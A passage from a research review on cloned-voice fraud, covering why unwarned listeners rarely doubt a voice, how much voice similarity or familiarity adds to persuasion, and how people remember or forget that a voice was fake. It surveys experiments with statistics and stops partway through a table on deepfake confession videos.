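In *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2025) imitated a real fraud more closely by combining cloned familiar voices with trusted phone numbers. Kuch and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that a familiar voice can still persuade people in an emotional situation even when the clone has technical flaws.

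## When are listeners least likely to question a voice?

Most of the listening experiments described so far began with a warning that some of the voices were synthetic, but a mother answering her phone gets no such warning. Bhatti and colleagues point out that researchers usually test isolated clips, whereas fraudsters use the voice to tell a story that conveys urgency and authority. A warning also prompts listeners to ask whether a voice is real, which gives them a reason to judge it slowly and systematically. Without one, they tend to judge quickly, by how the voice sounds.

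Laboratory tests also make fakes common. About half the clips are usually synthetic, so doubting a voice is a good bet, while almost every familiar voice on a real phone is genuine. Signal detection theory shows how much this should matter even to a perfectly sensible listener. Let N be the number of genuine calls for every cloned one. The best cut-off is the point where a sound is N times more typical of clones than of genuine speech, because there the two explanations are equally likely. If the two bell curves have the same width, a sound at a distance c above their midpoint is e^(d′c) times more typical of clones. Setting that equal to N gives:

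c = ln(N) / d′

In a test with equal numbers of clones and recordings, N is 1 and the best c is 0. Suppose instead that one call in 1,000 is a clone, and that the listener has a d′ of 0.73, the average in Barrington and colleagues' experiment. The best c is then 6.9 / 0.73, or about 9.5, and almost no voice would sound suspicious enough to reach it. If missing a clone is 100 times as bad as doubting a real caller, the effective N falls to about 10 and the best c to about 3.2. With no change in hearing ability, this listener would catch about one clone in 400, compared with 61% in the laboratory.

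The frequency and the costs are invented, but a reasonable person who goes by sound alone should hardly ever question a voice. Any reason for doubt has to come from something other than how the voice sounds.

### A fake that nobody was looking for

Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition*, hid a cloned voice in a game. Thirty-one people in the Czech Republic thought they were testing how convenient voice messages are. A narrator sent them five voice messages over WhatsApp, each with three statements about a country, and they replied by saying which one was false. One message used a clone of the narrator's voice. The researchers had reminded everyone to report anything out of the ordinary.

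None of the 31 listeners reacted to the cloned message, though one man asked to hear it again before answering the question like everyone else. In a questionnaire afterwards, 13 people mentioned that this message had poorer sound, and one mentioned something typical of a deepfake. When the researchers then explained that at least one message was fake, 30 of the 31 marked the cloned one, though four of those also marked a genuine one.

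So the clone wasn't hard to detect. The researchers had converted a woman's speech into the male narrator's voice, and twelve experts rated the result 3 out of 5. If each of the five people who wrongly marked a genuine message marked only one, listeners' sensitivity (d′) comes to about 3.6, which is very large for this field. That figure is inflated because people knew there was a fake and could compare five messages. But for listeners that sensitive to catch only one clone in 31, their cut-off for calling a message fake would have to be more than five standard deviations above a typical genuine message, which is hard to distinguish from not judging at all.

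About a third of the participants said it hadn't occurred to them that a recording might be fraudulent, because they were concentrating on the facts. Yet 26 of the 31 participants had heard of deepfakes, so general awareness did little to make them suspicious.

The participants were mostly young, many worked in IT, and all came from the researchers' own contacts. They had known the narrator's voice for only a few minutes and had nothing at stake. Prudký and Firc (2023), in *Assessing the Human Ability to Recognize Synthetic Speech in Ordinary Conversation*, had already reported the same experiment, so the two papers count as one result. That result agrees with Groh and colleagues' finding that people who had heard no mention of fakes voiced suspicion about only 13% of synthetic clips.

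### Framing, pictures and labels

The wording of a warning might matter too. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* analysed 47 people who passed the attention checks and had complete data, out of 152 who attempted its experiment in December 2025. Participants played the part of a social media moderator and marked any stretch of a clip that sounded synthetic. Half read that the clips came from a promising new communication technology, and half that a hostile group was targeting the platform's users. Before each clip they saw a picture, pleasant for some people and unpleasant for others. A random half of the clips, genuine or not, were labelled as coming from a verified source.

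On average, listeners marked 19% of the synthetic speech. The table shows how that share changed with each circumstance. The ranges are 95% margins calculated from the published standard errors.

| Circumstance | Change in synthetic speech marked | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile group instead of promising technology | −2 points | −11 to +8 |
| Unpleasant pictures instead of pleasant ones | +4 points | −5 to +13 |
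| No "verified source" label instead of a label | +3 points | −1 to +7 |

None of these effects was statistically significant, and the estimated effect of the warning about a hostile group was slightly in the wrong direction. But the ranges are wide, so the experiment could have missed an effect of seven points, which would be large on a base of 19%.

Listeners spent about half a minute less on a clip when it had the label, which looks like lower vigilance. But those who had read about the hostile group also spent less time per clip than those who had read about the new technology, even though a warning should make listeners more vigilant.

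The researchers suspect that the task itself made everyone suspicious. This seems right, because asking people to listen for synthetic speech is a much stronger warning than any story about who made it. The null results are therefore weak evidence of how a "verified" label would affect someone who hasn't been asked to inspect the call.

Listeners also rated the fully synthetic clips as worse than the genuine ones, though they marked only 8% of the speech in them. Like the 13 people who noticed the narrator's poor sound, they heard a difference but didn't conclude that the voice was fake.

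More specific notices may work better. *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged* starts from the finding that listeners tend to judge voices as human, especially when a voice has a regional dialect, presumably because they don't expect machines to speak that way. Its first experiment, with 150 participants, tested short notices explaining that AI can produce Scottish accents and dialects. The researchers concluded that such vigilance can be nudged. However, greater vigilance means that listeners are more inclined to judge a voice as AI, not that they are better at telling AI voices from human ones.

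### Listening while doing something else

The false-fame experiments suggested that distraction should impair checking more than recognition. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* reports the most direct test of this with cloned voices. Thirty people heard about 15 seconds of each of four newsreaders' real voices, then judged whether clips of them were genuine. During half the clips, they also watched digits change on a screen every 0.8 seconds and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1.

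Listeners were right 66% of the time while watching the digits and 68% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a drop of nearly ten percentage points. The digits were also not much of a burden, since only 11 of the 30 listeners said that judging the voices was easier without them. Listeners differed more in how many fakes they caught while watching the digits, so the distraction may have hurt some and helped others.

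The same people then judged eight clips with news footage that didn't show the speaker, and accuracy rose to 75%. The researchers suggest that something to look at may help people concentrate. But the videos always came last, after 48 clips with the same four voices, so practice may also have helped. Accuracy had already risen from 65% to 68% between the first and second blocks, though that increase was not significant.

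Distraction did not significantly reduce people's ability to remember who had said what in Hanway, Akehurst and colleagues (2024), *Who Said What?* The participants, 102 students and university staff, played police interviewers and watched recordings of five young women describing the same attack. Half of them also had to write down follow-up questions as they watched. This group answered 77% of the questions about details correctly, against 83% for the others. They correctly identified the witness who had supplied each detail 40% of the time, against 43% for the others.

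Source-monitoring research suggests the opposite, that distraction should impair memory for who spoke at least as much as memory for what they said. However, both groups did poorly on a task where guessing would give 20%, and the witnesses were similar in age and sex. Neither experiment put participants under strain close to that of a ransom call. The experiments don't settle the prediction about distraction, and they don't support the common assumption that a busy listener is bound to do worse.

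### A stranger takes over the call

People can fail to question a real voice too. Fenn, Shintel and colleagues (2011), in *When less is heard than meets the ear*, telephoned people and interviewed them, supposedly for a study of memories of smells. After the third of twelve questions, a different woman took over without saying so. Jarrett (2011), in *Change deafness*, gives the results for each version of the experiment:

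- With no warning, one person in 16 noticed the new speaker, and one in 24 when the researchers tried again.
- When people knew beforehand that the voice might change, nine of 12 noticed, and six of those could say exactly when.
- When a man took over from a woman, 11 of 12 noticed without any warning.

The unwarned listeners remembered something about the voices. When given one interviewer's voice and a stranger's, 74% picked the interviewer's. But they chose the first interviewer's voice no more often than the second's, so their memory was coarse. Fenn and colleagues argue that people assume the person on the other end of the line will stay the same, which frees them to attend to the message.

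In *Did you hear that?*, Dickerson and Gaston (2014) review how listeners miss changes in many kinds of sounds. They attribute this to how similar the sounds are and how uncertain listeners are about what to listen for, not to limits of attention and memory. The telephone results fit either explanation, because people who know the voice may change are both more attentive and less uncertain.

These interviewers were all strangers, and a mother would surely notice sooner if someone else took over from her daughter. But the habit of not checking again carries over to cloned voices. If people decide who is speaking early in a call and then stop checking, a fraudster's clone has to convince them only once. In Deborah Del Mastro's call, the voice returned after about four hours, when she had already spent the morning acting on her first identification.

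### Expecting a certain caller

A name or number on the screen can convince people of a caller's identity before anyone speaks. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues placed imitation scam calls to 3,000 people at a university who didn't know about the experiment. They ran ten versions of the call over a working week and found that faking the caller ID significantly affected how well the scam worked. Because caller ID is very easy to fake, Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2024) tested spoken warnings about incoming calls with 36 blind and 36 sighted people in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, and found that people heed them.

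*You Creep! It Really Worked!* tested a cloned familiar voice combined with a trusted phone number on seven pairs of relatives or friends. The researchers judged the combination highly persuasive, and participants thought it would work best in a family emergency. Because the sample was small and both cues were present at once, the results can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the number.

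Zhang, Xian and Schuab, in *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, interviewed seven people about deepfake scams. The interviewees had relied on familiar voices and the social situation rather than checking. They more readily believed impersonations of people they knew moderately well, and were less likely to check them. A colleague's voice, for example, is familiar enough to recognise but perhaps not familiar enough for the listener to notice small faults, and ringing a colleague back to check may feel rude.

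Listeners can also doubt a voice because of what it says. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* found that people rated AI voices lower on every measure when the voices delivered a scam instead of neutral content, and attributed the suspicion to the scenario rather than to flaws in the voice. Some listeners in the newsreader experiment also called a clip fake because the news sounded implausible, although the genuine and cloned versions used identical words.

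### Bad lines and crying voices

Listeners can blame a poor connection for anything odd about a voice. Some of Malinka and colleagues' participants said they had noticed the cloned message's lower quality but thought it was to be expected. Similarly, in the memory experiments, people who could see why a word was easy to read stopped attributing that ease to having seen the word before. Malinka and colleagues' participants, however, wrongly attributed the lower quality they had noticed to the recording.

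Sound quality affects warned listeners too. In a second experiment by Malinka and colleagues, 85 people heard pairs of clips, one real and one fake, and tried to pick the fake. Those with headphones were right 91.5% of the time, and those with loudspeakers 81.4%. People used whatever equipment they had, so the headphone group may have differed in other ways. Many of the fakes were also deliberately noisy.

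Traditional phone networks discard most of the sound above about 3,400 hertz. This removes some signs of synthesis, but also some of what makes a voice recognisable. It is an open question which loss matters more when the cloned voice is a relative's.

Listeners also attribute flaws in a cloned voice to crying or shouting when they already expect to hear that person. A mother with no one in mind might not recognise even her own daughter's real sobs.

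That is an inference rather than a measured result. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, the pictures shown before the clips may have altered the listeners' mood a little, but the speakers were strangers to them and were not in distress.

### Belief by default

*Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, would explain much of this. According to the theory, people assume that others are honest and don't even consider that they might be lying until something triggers the thought. Levine thinks this is a good arrangement, because conversation couldn't function otherwise and most people are honest most of the time. But it also means that a liar who arouses no suspicion will succeed.

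Participants in lie-detection experiments are right about 54% of the time and lean towards believing, even though the experimenter has asked them to look for lies. Levine (2021) argues in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that people detect almost no lies without such a prompt. His favourite example is that real participants almost never suspect a research assistant posing as one of them. This theory predicts the cloned narrator's near-perfect record of passing as genuine.

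Levine also reports that suspicion makes people better at catching lies but worse at believing truths, and that the gains and losses roughly cancel. In signal detection terms, the response criterion (c) shifts while sensitivity (d′) stays about the same. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern after training listeners on labelled voices. According to Levine, people outside the laboratory catch lies by checking facts and weighing plausibility and motive, not by studying the speaker's manner.

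In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (2020), researchers made people distrustful, and those people then judged truth-tellers to be more deceitful than liars. Levine thinks this effect is too large to believe, given how weak most signs of lying are, and suspects that a few untypical speakers produced it. His objection is good, and it applies equally to voice experiments that use only one or two speakers.

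The more serious challenge is a rival theory of what happens before any trigger. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, describe this theory, in which people use reliable cues when they have them and otherwise make an educated guess, based on most communication being honest. Street and Kingstone (2016) defend a similar position in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*. Spinoza held that understanding a statement already means believing it, while Descartes held that belief is a separate decision. Using the formula for the best c amounts to an educated guess of this kind, and it also leads to near-total trust. An unwarned listener who believes everything could therefore be guessing sensibly or not judging at all.

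### Telling the explanations apart

The source-monitoring framework and Levine's theory both predict that an unwarned listener will usually accept a good clone. Under the source-monitoring framework, the listener always judges where the voice came from, quickly and mostly by resemblance. Under Levine's theory, she accepts what the caller says, including the caller's supposed identity, until something seems wrong. Both may be right, since the first is mainly about identity and the second about honesty, but they differ on what would change her mind.

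If people accept cloned voices because they resemble the real ones, acceptance should fall as the copies get worse, even without a warning. If people instead believe a voice by default, a mediocre clone or even a stock voice should be accepted nearly as often as a perfect copy until the mismatch is big enough to notice. The telephone interviews seem to fit the second pattern, since almost nobody noticed a change to another woman but almost everybody noticed a change to a man. However, two degrees of difference are too few to show whether acceptance falls gradually or suddenly. Averages could also mislead, because if each person stops believing at a different point, the group's acceptance will fall gradually even if each person's changes suddenly.

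On the source-monitoring view, distracting an unwarned listener should make her more likely to accept a cloned voice as genuine, because distraction interferes with checking. On Levine's view, she isn't checking, so distraction should matter only after something has made her suspicious. The newsreader experiment can't distinguish between these views because everyone in it knew that some clips were fake. Doing so would require running the same task with and without a warning.

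A general reminder that callers may lie should be enough to break Levine's default assumption that people are honest. Source monitoring also requires the listener to have the right alternative source in mind. A mother who has heard only about telephone fraud might doubt every word a caller says and still be certain that her daughter is crying in the background. A warning that software can copy voices gives her a second possible source for the sound.

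The last comparison looks the most useful, and it doesn't require frightening anyone. Researchers could repeat the WhatsApp game with a friend of each participant as the narrator, and clone that friend's voice for one message. Some participants would get no warning, some a warning about fraud and some a warning about cloning. Afterwards, before mentioning that any message was fake, the researchers would ask who had sent each one. They would need only the friend's permission and an unremarkable cover story.

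## Does a familiar or similar voice make a message more persuasive?

Headlines about voice cloning tend to say that familiar voices persuade, which could mean that a voice is more persuasive if it resembles the listener's own, if it sounds ordinary, or if it imitates somebody the listener trusts. The evidence for these claims is very uneven, and people often confuse them. For example, in the University of Cincinnati's *UC research* (2026), an announcement of a study led by the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun, Emily Glass writes that people are more likely to comply with voices like those of people they know and trust. But Hyun's team compared speakers' voices with the listener's own or with an average voice, and as Glass and Hyun describe the experiments, none used a clone of anyone the listener knew.

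### Voices that resemble the listener's own

In a study published in the Journal of Marketing Research, Hyun and her colleagues first looked at *Shark Tank*, a television show on which entrepreneurs ask a panel of investors for money. They used software to compare the timbre of the entrepreneurs' and investors' voices, and found that pitches did better when the voices were alike. Glass puts the sample at more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons. That figure probably counts each pitch once for every investor who heard it, because at about four pitches an episode the show must have broadcast fewer than 2,000 in that time.

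This result is a correlation. Hyun said in Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) that it holds after allowing for gender and pitch. But people with similar voices may also share an accent, an age or a background, and any of these could make an investor like an entrepreneur more.

The team then ran four experiments in which people listened to advertisements and put more trust in voices closer to their own. Hyun's dissertation, *A Threat or a Promise?* (2023), had already reported five laboratory studies in which a similar voice also made listeners more willing to accept a recommendation, whether the speaker was a real person or an AI voice posing as one. Glass doesn't say how large any of the experimental effects were.

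Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, report effect sizes. They represented each voice as a speaker embedding, a list of 256 numbers, and measured how similar two voices were by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

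In the last of five experiments, 93 Germans recorded a few sentences and later rated 100 strangers of their own gender, hearing each for up to five seconds. They tended to rate strangers as more likable and trustworthy when the strangers' voices were more like their own. For the typical listener, the correlation was 0.15 for likability and 0.16 for trustworthiness. Squared, these correlations mean that similarity accounted for only 2% or 3% of the variation in how that listener ranked the voices.

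The effect looks bigger at the extremes. Jaggy and colleagues sorted the voices into ten bands of similarity, and their fitted curve for likability rises from about 47 out of 100 in the least similar band to a little under 60 in the most similar. The curve steepens as similarity increases, so a close copy of the listener's voice might be liked even more, but the experiment used only real voices.

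Listeners may be swayed by a similarity they don't notice. In another experiment, people rated how similar strangers' voices sounded to their own, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the software's, typically at 0.11. Alternatively, the software may be measuring something else that people share with those they like, such as a regional accent.

Hyun suggests that listeners take a voice like their own as a sign that the speaker belongs to their group. Jaggy and colleagues favour the idea that people think well of themselves and so think well of anyone who resembles them. A third possibility, from memory research, is that such a voice is easy to process and listeners mistake that ease for a reason to trust the speaker. All three explanations predict the same ratings, so the experiments can't distinguish between them.

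### A clone of the listener's own voice

Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2022), in *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, tested cloned voices, rather than similar ones, in a game played for money. The 1,118 participants, from the United States and Canada, phoned a number and read out a consent statement. Software immediately cloned some participants' voices. Each participant then played one round of the game with a partner.

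In a review of a later version of the experiment for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars write about research they admire, Eyal Zamir explains that a player could keep $1.25 or hand it over to a partner. If the player handed it over, the partner could take $3.50 and leave the player nothing, or roll a die that paid the player $3.50 unless it came up 1. In the 2022 experiment, the partner was always a computer program that rolled the die, but the players didn't know that it would.

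Before choosing, some players got a message from their partner, usually a promise to roll. They read it, or heard it in a stock male voice or a clone of their own voice. The rates below are calculated from the published statistical model and the overall rate of trust, 75.4%.

| Message from the partner | Players | Players who handed over the money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 567 | 68% |
| Spoken in a stock male voice | 215 | 79% |
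| Written | 109 | 83% |
| Spoken in a clone of the player's voice | 227 | 86% |

The clone raised trust by about seven points more than the stock voice, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Part of that difference may be unrelated to likeness, because the stock voice was male for everyone and so matched women worse than men. The clone's lead over the written message could easily be due to chance. Receiving a promise made a larger difference than the voice that delivered it, since even a written promise raised trust by roughly 15 points over silence.

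These clones were rough because the software had only a phone recording to copy. The team's later paper in Management Science, *Digital Lyrebirds*, reports the same effect of cloning and finds that it grows with the clarity and quality of the audio, so today's clones might have a larger effect. But Hyun expects that a voice too close to the listener's own could seem creepy, and the AI voices in her experiments were never exact copies.

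About 75% of players handed over the money whether or not they had been told their partner was a machine. The highest rate, 89.5%, came from players who had been told and who heard a clone of their own voice. Zamir points out that nobody told them the machine was imitating them, and that disclosing this might have had a larger effect.

The memory research gives a reason to agree with him. In Jacoby and Whitehouse's experiment, people discounted the ease of reading a word only when they could see what had made it easy. A player who learns that the partner is software still doesn't know why its voice is so agreeable. Most people who met an android speaking in a clone of their own voice didn't immediately recognise the voice as theirs.

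### Ordinary-sounding voices

Hyun's team studied more than 2,000 campaigns on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, and found that campaigns did better when the speaker's voice was closer to average. The team compared speakers with an average voice because it had no recordings of the backers and couldn't measure how much each speaker sounded like them.

Glass reports a gain of hundreds of dollars per contributor. That is hard to believe, because most people who back a Kickstarter project pledge less than a hundred dollars in total. The figure may instead be per campaign. In her dissertation on 2,791 campaigns, Hyun also found that the link was weaker for projects that Kickstarter's staff had endorsed. She takes this as a sign that voices matter most when people have little other information.

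An average voice is a sensible substitute for the listener's own. It has the smallest average squared distance from everyone's voice, which makes it the best choice for addressing everyone at once. But it is still some distance from most listeners' voices, so if similarity to the listener has a small effect, an average voice should have a smaller one.

Jaggy and colleagues found that how typical a voice was had almost no effect on how listeners rated it. They had 98 listeners rate 100 male speakers, and measured each speaker's typicality as his mean similarity to all the other men in the collection. Typical voices were no more likable, and the usual correlation between typicality and trustworthiness was 0.04. This also strengthens their finding about listeners' own voices, because if that finding only reflected a taste for typical voices, the typical speakers should have scored well here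 too.

Some earlier researchers found that people prefer average voices, but they made the averages by blending recordings. Jaggy and colleagues note that blending also makes a voice less noisy, so listeners may have liked the cleaner sound. Cloning software can smooth a voice in a similar way, which might be why listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found some synthetic voices more trustworthy than real ones.

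Kickstarter speakers with average voices may just be native speakers, or people who paid for a decent microphone. Hyun's correlation is worth following up, but so far there is little reason to think that sounding ordinary persuades anyone.

### What words can do without a voice

The money game suggests that the message matters more than the voice. Experiments with written conversations show how persuasive words can be without a voice.

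For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) arranged 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In their first experiment, people rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. Some partners were AI systems instructed to supply information, the best strategy in earlier work. The others were humans, ranging from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

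The table gives the shift in opinion that people achieved, measured against a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among online workers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

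The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a person. In a second experiment, coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this made no significant difference to how persuasive they were.

The AI replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. The test changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

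The finding that AI out-persuades experts in writing may therefore not hold for phone calls, where skilled people might do better. The debaters were typing about 34 words a minute, and most people speak more than four times as fast. The AI would have to slow down to a pace a listener can follow, and would need about two minutes to say its average reply.

There is little direct evidence on spoken conversations. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people discussed a proposition with an AI that answered in synthetic speech, and their opinions moved more than those of people who had neutral conversations. The opinions of two groups who typed, with 32 and 106 members, also moved more. But the listeners could also see a transcript, and the total of 171 participants seems to leave only nine for the neutral conversations. This is enough to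 show that an AI can persuade by voice, but not whether it persuades better by voice than by text.

### From opinions to actions

People may change a rating on a screen without being willing to act on it. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore compared AI systems with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Both asked for real donations to Save the Children, and the AI was more than three times as effective. As before, the conversations were in writing, and the persuaders were strangers to the people they asked.

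Schanke and colleagues cite a field experiment in China by Luo and colleagues (2019). A voice chatbot phoned a loan company's customers and asked whether they wanted to renew. When it disclosed that it was a machine, renewals fell by as much as 79.7%.

Disclosure had a huge effect on the sales calls but made no difference in the money game. Schanke and colleagues suspect that the voices in their game were so rough that players could tell they were synthetic without being told. The customers also had much more at stake, and people who get a sales call have reason to look for an excuse to hang up. A tactic that works in a game for $1.25 may therefore fail when someone asks for a large sum.

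### The voice of someone the listener trusts

A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice relies on the mother's trust in her daughter, not on a preference for certain kinds of voice. In experiments with animated characters, Kuch and colleagues tested whether trust in a person carries over to anything that speaks with that person's voice.

When a character spoke in a clone of a content creator's voice, followers' trust in the character was no closer to their trust in the creator than when it spoke in a stranger's voice. The same was true of how competent they thought the character was.

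Kuch and colleagues suggest that listeners compare a clone of a familiar voice with the original, so they notice its flaws. They judge a voice that merely resembles their own less strictly. This explanation fits Rosi and colleagues' finding that people rated clones of their friends' voices as no more trustworthy than real recordings, and sometimes as less so.

These results count against the idea that a familiar timbre makes people trust whatever speaks with it. They have less bearing on fraud, because the followers knew that an animated character wasn't the creator, whereas Deborah Del Mastro believed that her daughter was on the line. The voice didn't need to sound especially trustworthy to her. It only had to convince her that her daughter was speaking, because she would then act out of love for her daughter.

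A little arithmetic separates the two effects. Let a be the chance that a listener accepts the caller as the person the caller claims to be. Let p be the chance that she complies if she accepts this, and q the chance that she complies if she doesn't. Then:

P(complies) = ap + (1 − a)q

Friends and followers rated how pleasant or trustworthy a clone sounded, and those qualities might change p a little. But the main purpose of a clone is to raise a. Compared with a stranger's voice telling the same story, a clone adds the increase in a multiplied by (p − q).

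No published experiment seems to have measured how often people accept and obey a clone of someone close to them, compared with another voice making the same request. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 60% of parents would believe a cloned voice was their child, and 40% would believe a sobbing stranger was. If half of the parents who believed it paid, and 2% of those who didn't, the clone would raise the share of parents who paid from about 21% to 31%.

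*You Creep! It Really Worked!* comes closest to testing whether a familiar voice makes a message more persuasive. In each of its seven pairs, one person provided a voice for cloning and the other received the scam call. But every call also came from a trusted number, and the study had no comparison calls in another voice, so we can't tell how much the familiar voice contributed.

A larger experiment is feasible in principle. Tu and colleagues have made simulated scam calls to unsuspecting people on a large scale. Imitating people's own relatives without warning would be much harder to justify, but researchers could ask for a small favour instead of a ransom and get consent from the person whose voice they copy.

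There is good evidence that an AI's words can change opinions and raise donations, and modest evidence that people trust a voice more when it resembles their own. We don't yet know how much a loved one's cloned voice adds to a fraudster's story. It adds little if frightened parents would take almost any sobbing young woman for their daughter, and the trick did work before cloning existed. But if most parents would notice a stranger's voice, the fraud depends almost entirely on the clone.

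## What do people remember after hearing a cloned voice?

Experiments on persuasion mostly measure opinions within minutes of the message. But people often act days or weeks after hearing something, when they may remember the words but not the source. Suppose a voter hears a clone of a senator's voice and knows it is a clone. She still remembers the words in his voice, which links them to him. The fact that the recording was fake is a separate detail, and if she forgets it, she may come to believe that he said those things.

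No published experiment seems to have followed listeners through that whole sequence. The evidence for the separate steps comes mostly from studies of written statements, with some from video and very little from synthetic speech.

### How quickly a label fades

Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, showed 122 students 80 written statements about invented brands. Half were labelled "Advertisement", and half were labelled as coming from an independent product-testing institute. The students rated each statement's credibility from −3 to +3, spent about ten minutes memorising digits, and then took a surprise test.

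At first, plausible statements scored 1.37 on average when they were labelled as coming from the institute and 0.66 when they were labelled as advertising. Ten minutes later the scores were 0.91 and 0.64, so most of the difference had disappeared. Using the multinomial model, which separates memory from guessing, Bell and colleagues estimated that students who recognised an advertisement also remembered its label 32% of the time if it was plausible and 2% of the time if it was implausible, though the second estimate is very uncertain. In a repeat with 111 students, in which a third of the statements had no label, the estimate was 8% for both kinds.

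Students who had forgotten the label guessed the source from the content. They tended to attribute far-fetched claims to advertising and believable ones to the institute, although the experimenters had assigned the labels at random. People who remember a cloned senator's words but not the warning would presumably judge whether the words sound like something he would say. If so, a believable fake statement would be more dangerous in the long run than an outrageous one.

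How people guess also depends on how many unreliable messages they have met. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2022), in *Coping with high advertising exposure*, made advertising a quarter of the statements for 47 students and three-quarters for another 46. Students who saw more advertising remembered the labels better and were readier to guess "advertising" when they didn't remember. Putting the published estimates into the model gives the chance of each kind of error:

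| Error | A quarter advertising | Three-quarters advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting an advertisement to the institute | 34% | 13% |
| Taking the institute's statement for advertising | 34% | 44% |

If people react to clones in the same way, a large number of fakes would make them less likely to believe a senator said something he didn't, but more likely to dismiss what he really said.

### Can a discredited message gain influence?

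The sleeper effect occurs when a message from a source people distrust persuades them more after a delay than it did at first. The usual explanation is that they remember the message but lose track of the reason to doubt it.

Bell and colleagues' first experiment doesn't show this. The advertisements were no more credible after ten minutes than before. The gap closed because the institute's statements became less credible once people forgot the labels.

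The sleeper effect occurs only under certain conditions. Kumkale and Albarracín combined the available experiments in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* and found that a discredited message gained influence over time when both its arguments and the reason to doubt it had made a strong initial impression. The gain was larger among people who were able or motivated to think about the message, and among those who learned about the source only after receiving it.

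*The continued influence effect and situation models* suggests why it should matter whether people learn that a speaker is unreliable before or after hearing them. People who know from the start take this into account as they work out what happened, but those who find out later have already formed their account of events, and their new doubt is only weakly linked to what they believe. The researchers waited 45 minutes before testing people, which they thought was long enough for that link to fade.

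Listeners usually are not told that a voice is cloned until afterwards, if at all. The sleeper effect should therefore be strongest when a correction comes the next day. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* provides some evidence that warnings wear off, since warnings about fake news online helped readers only briefly before their political bias returned. That experiment used news stories, not voices.

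### Hearing it again

People also tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. One explanation, like Jacoby's for false fame, is that the statement is easier to process the second time and people mistake that ease for truth. Another is that they forget where they first came across the statement and assume it came from an independent source.

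According to *The Trajectory of Truth*, a longer gap between the two encounters should weaken the effect if it comes from ease, which wears off, and strengthen it if it comes from forgetting the source, which takes time. The study tested people at delays from a few minutes to a month, and the effect shrank. Forgetting may still contribute, but it can't be the main cause.

When a cloned clip goes viral, people can encounter the same words many times, including in reports that debunk it. It is less clear how well a "false" label keeps that repetition from making the words seem true. A 2026 review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, gathered about 360 results, but only 40 came from statements presented with some indication that they were false, and only 41 involved a delay of more than a week.

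### Remembering that it was a machine

People seem to keep poor track of whether a machine produced what they read, even when truth isn't at issue. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz. The participants read 84 trivia statements, each on a mock-up of one of six websites. Three sites, such as a chatbot, had content written by AI, and three, such as an online encyclopedia, had content written by people. After a filler task, the participants had to say which site each statement had come from.

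Participants who forgot which site a statement came from but remembered that an AI wrote it should have picked another AI site. They did so hardly more often than guessing would produce. When they recognised a statement but not its site, they had an estimated 0% chance of remembering that an AI wrote it and a 12% chance of remembering that a human did. They also remembered almost nothing about the individual sites, so they may have ignored sources altogether.

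Listeners remember more about a speaker than about a label saying the voice is cloned. In Simons and colleagues' trivia experiment, young adults often remembered a speaker's sex after forgetting which person it was. A voice conveys information about the speaker in every word, whereas listeners have to notice a label separately. A cloned voice conveys information about the person it imitates, who didn't say the words.

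People also confuse their own work with a machine's. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), 184 people thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each. A chatbot helped with the idea, the sentence, both or neither. About a week later, participants had to say which ideas and sentences it had helped them produce.

When the chatbot supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the source of the idea were 95% lower than when the participant had done both. Someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time would be right only about 31% of the time. Participants also overestimated their accuracy. A cloned voice causes a different kind of confusion, but these results show source memory failing after a realistic delay.

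### Fakes that influence people who know they are fake

A fake video can influence people even before they have had time to forget a warning about it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fake video of someone confessing and asked straight afterwards whether that person was guilty. In two experiments a fictional official admitted taking a bribe, and in a third a fictional vegan influencer admitted eating meat. Before watching, some viewers read that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video", some read only that deepfakes exist, and some got no warning. Other viewers saw real footage of an actor performing the same script. The table shows how many judged the person guilty because of the video.

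| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, fake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
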